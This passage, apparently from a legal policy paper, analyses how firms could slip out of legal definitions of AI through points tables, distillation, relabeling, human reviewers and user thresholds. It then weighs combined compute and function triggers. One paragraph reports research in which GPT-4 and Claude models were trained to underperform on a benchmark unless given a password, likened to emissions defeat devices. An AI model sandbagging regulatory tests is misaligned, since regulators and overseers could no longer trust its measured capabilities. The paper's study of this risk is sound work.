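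The Act is too new for there to be much evidence of firms changing their systems to fall outside its definition of AI, so the argument relies mostly on precedents. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. A bank that replaces its regression with a hand-written points table would be doing much the same thing.

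The table lists the cheapest way for a firm to fall outside each definition while keeping its product. The €6,000 is an illustrative cost for three weeks of an analyst's time.

| Definition | Cheapest way out | Cost to the firm | Does the harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU list, 2021 | Have people do the work | High for most products | Depends on the people |
| EU final text | Copy the model's findings into a hand-written points table | About €6,000 | Hardly |
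| 10^26 line | Distill another company's frontier model | Less than training a large model | Somewhat |
| Predictive decisions | The same points table | About €6,000 | Hardly |
| SB 976 | Stop using viewing history, or turn off autoplay | Lost viewing time | Probably |
| Dependence ban | Describe the aim as user satisfaction | Almost nothing | No |
| Long-term planning agent | Describe the product as following instructions | Almost nothing | No |

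Changing the method works for scores based on a short list of facts, but not for a feed or a chatbot. The supplier of the re-arrest regression could round its weights to whole points and print them on a card, and the court would detain nearly the same defendants.

Yew and colleagues describe another option, "reverse AI washing", in which a firm keeps its learned model but puts ordinary software on top of it. For example, a model could label every video overnight, and a hand-written rule could then choose among the labels. The firm would argue that the program people use follows rules set by humans. This argument seems weak, since the learned model is still part of the system, but the Act does not address it directly. Yew and colleagues want lawmakers to say that such combinations remain in scope.

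Distilling is unusual because it may save the firm money even before compliance costs are counted. At the prices assumed earlier, the 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $18 million even if a 400-billion-parameter teacher wrote all its training text, compared with $140 million for a run at the 10^26 line. The harm falls somewhat, because the small model is usually weaker and the developer of the frontier model still has to assess its own product. A firm that wants to keep a large model can instead try to obscure how much compute it used for training. Yew and colleagues note that training spread over many separate devices is hard to measure, so a developer might plausibly say it didn't know it had crossed the line.

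Relabeling the objective is easiest where the law depends on what a company intended. The companion app's managers can replace "dependence" with "satisfaction" in every document in an afternoon without changing how the chatbot behaves. Labels also matter under the EU's AI Act, which treats education as a high-risk use. Yew and colleagues therefore expect some firms to present a teaching product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

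The shop agent's developer could falsely label it an assistant that carries out its owner's wishes, without changing the agent. Or it could train the agent on tasks that end after a day, so that the agent has less reason to plan for the following month. That training would probably make the agent safer, but it would also make it worse at running a shop, so a firm would try the label first.

Adding a human reviewer exempts a firm only if the rule is limited to software that replaces human judgment. For the lender in the earlier example, review costs $600 per 1,000 applicants (20 hours at $30 an hour). For the court it costs nothing, because a judge already decides on bail. Such a rule would therefore never have covered the re-arrest score, but a rule with the word "assist" would cover it however many people reviewed the result.

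Yew and colleagues think that a firm might also use a reviewer to escape the EU's definition, by arguing that software that only gives advice has no autonomy. The Commission's guidelines make this argument difficult because they count a recommendation as an output and treat producing one unaided as enough autonomy. If the tactic does succeed, reviewers may rely too heavily on the software to prevent the harm.

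SB 976 is the only one of the seven definitions for which the easiest way to avoid coverage is a change the legislature wanted, which is to stop using personal history in the feed. A feed without personal history can still promote angry posts.

### Combining triggers

Several of these rules already combine conditions. Schuett observes that the term "AI" in the 2021 proposal was an "empty shell", and that the proposal's real scope came from pairing its list of techniques with a list of high-risk uses. This pairing solves the route planner problem. SB 976 pairs a function with the user's age.

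Adding a condition with "and" removes some false alarms but gives firms another way to avoid regulation, while adding one with "or" has the opposite effect. The table shows what happens when a drafter combines the planning definition with a condition on compute. The scheduler is the thirty-year maintenance program, which is harmless and uses very little compute.

| Rule | Coding model | Shop agent | Maintenance scheduler |
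|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent, and above 10^25 FLOP | Arguable | Out | Out |
| Planning agent, or above 10^26 FLOP | In | In | In |
| Planning agent, and above 10^23 FLOP | Arguable | In | Out |
| Planning agent above 10^23 FLOP, or any model above 10^26 | In | In | Out |

The last rule gives the right answer in all three cases. It sets a low compute floor to exclude trivial programs and a high compute threshold above which function no longer matters. At the assumed prices, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000, so the floor would exempt most hobbyists and ordinary planning software. But the law would again have to count the compute behind any model the developer started from, since adapting an existing model into a shop agent might cost only $50,000. The floor would also have to fall as training methods improved.

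A drafter could try to measure the dangerous property itself. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring a system's agency separately from its intelligence and regulating that agency directly, but concedes that the tools for measuring or controlling it are lacking. Test results are also easier to fake than compute, because a developer could make its model do badly on whatever test the law adopted. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 and Claude models so that a password controlled how well they performed on a benchmark. Yew and colleagues compare this to the devices that Volkswagen installed to reduce its cars' emissions during tests.

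A compute threshold doesn't help with the companion chatbot, because its harm doesn't depend on a large model. The number of users is a better second condition. China, for example, requires a security assessment at 100,000 monthly users. A user threshold makes sense if each user suffers a little and the total harm matters. It also exempts a student who builds a chatbot for twenty friends.

This kind of threshold misses risky apps that fall just below it. If 2% of an app's 90,000 monthly users are especially easy to manipulate, 1,800 people are at risk, but the app is still below the threshold. A company could also stay below it by splitting one app into two with different names, unless the law added up the users of affiliated services, as SB 53 does with revenue.

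For systems that make decisions about people, the law would have to count the people the system scores rather than its users. Five officials might use the benefits spreadsheet while hundreds of thousands of claimants wait for their money. Even the number of people scored would be a poor test for the re-arrest regression, because a small court might score only 300 defendants a year, and a mistake could send any of them to jail.

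Drafters can avoid some of this by using size to set how heavy a firm's duties are instead of whether the law applies. China's Measures do roughly that, so a company that splits its app in two to stay below the threshold can avoid the assessment but is still banned from trying to make users dependent.
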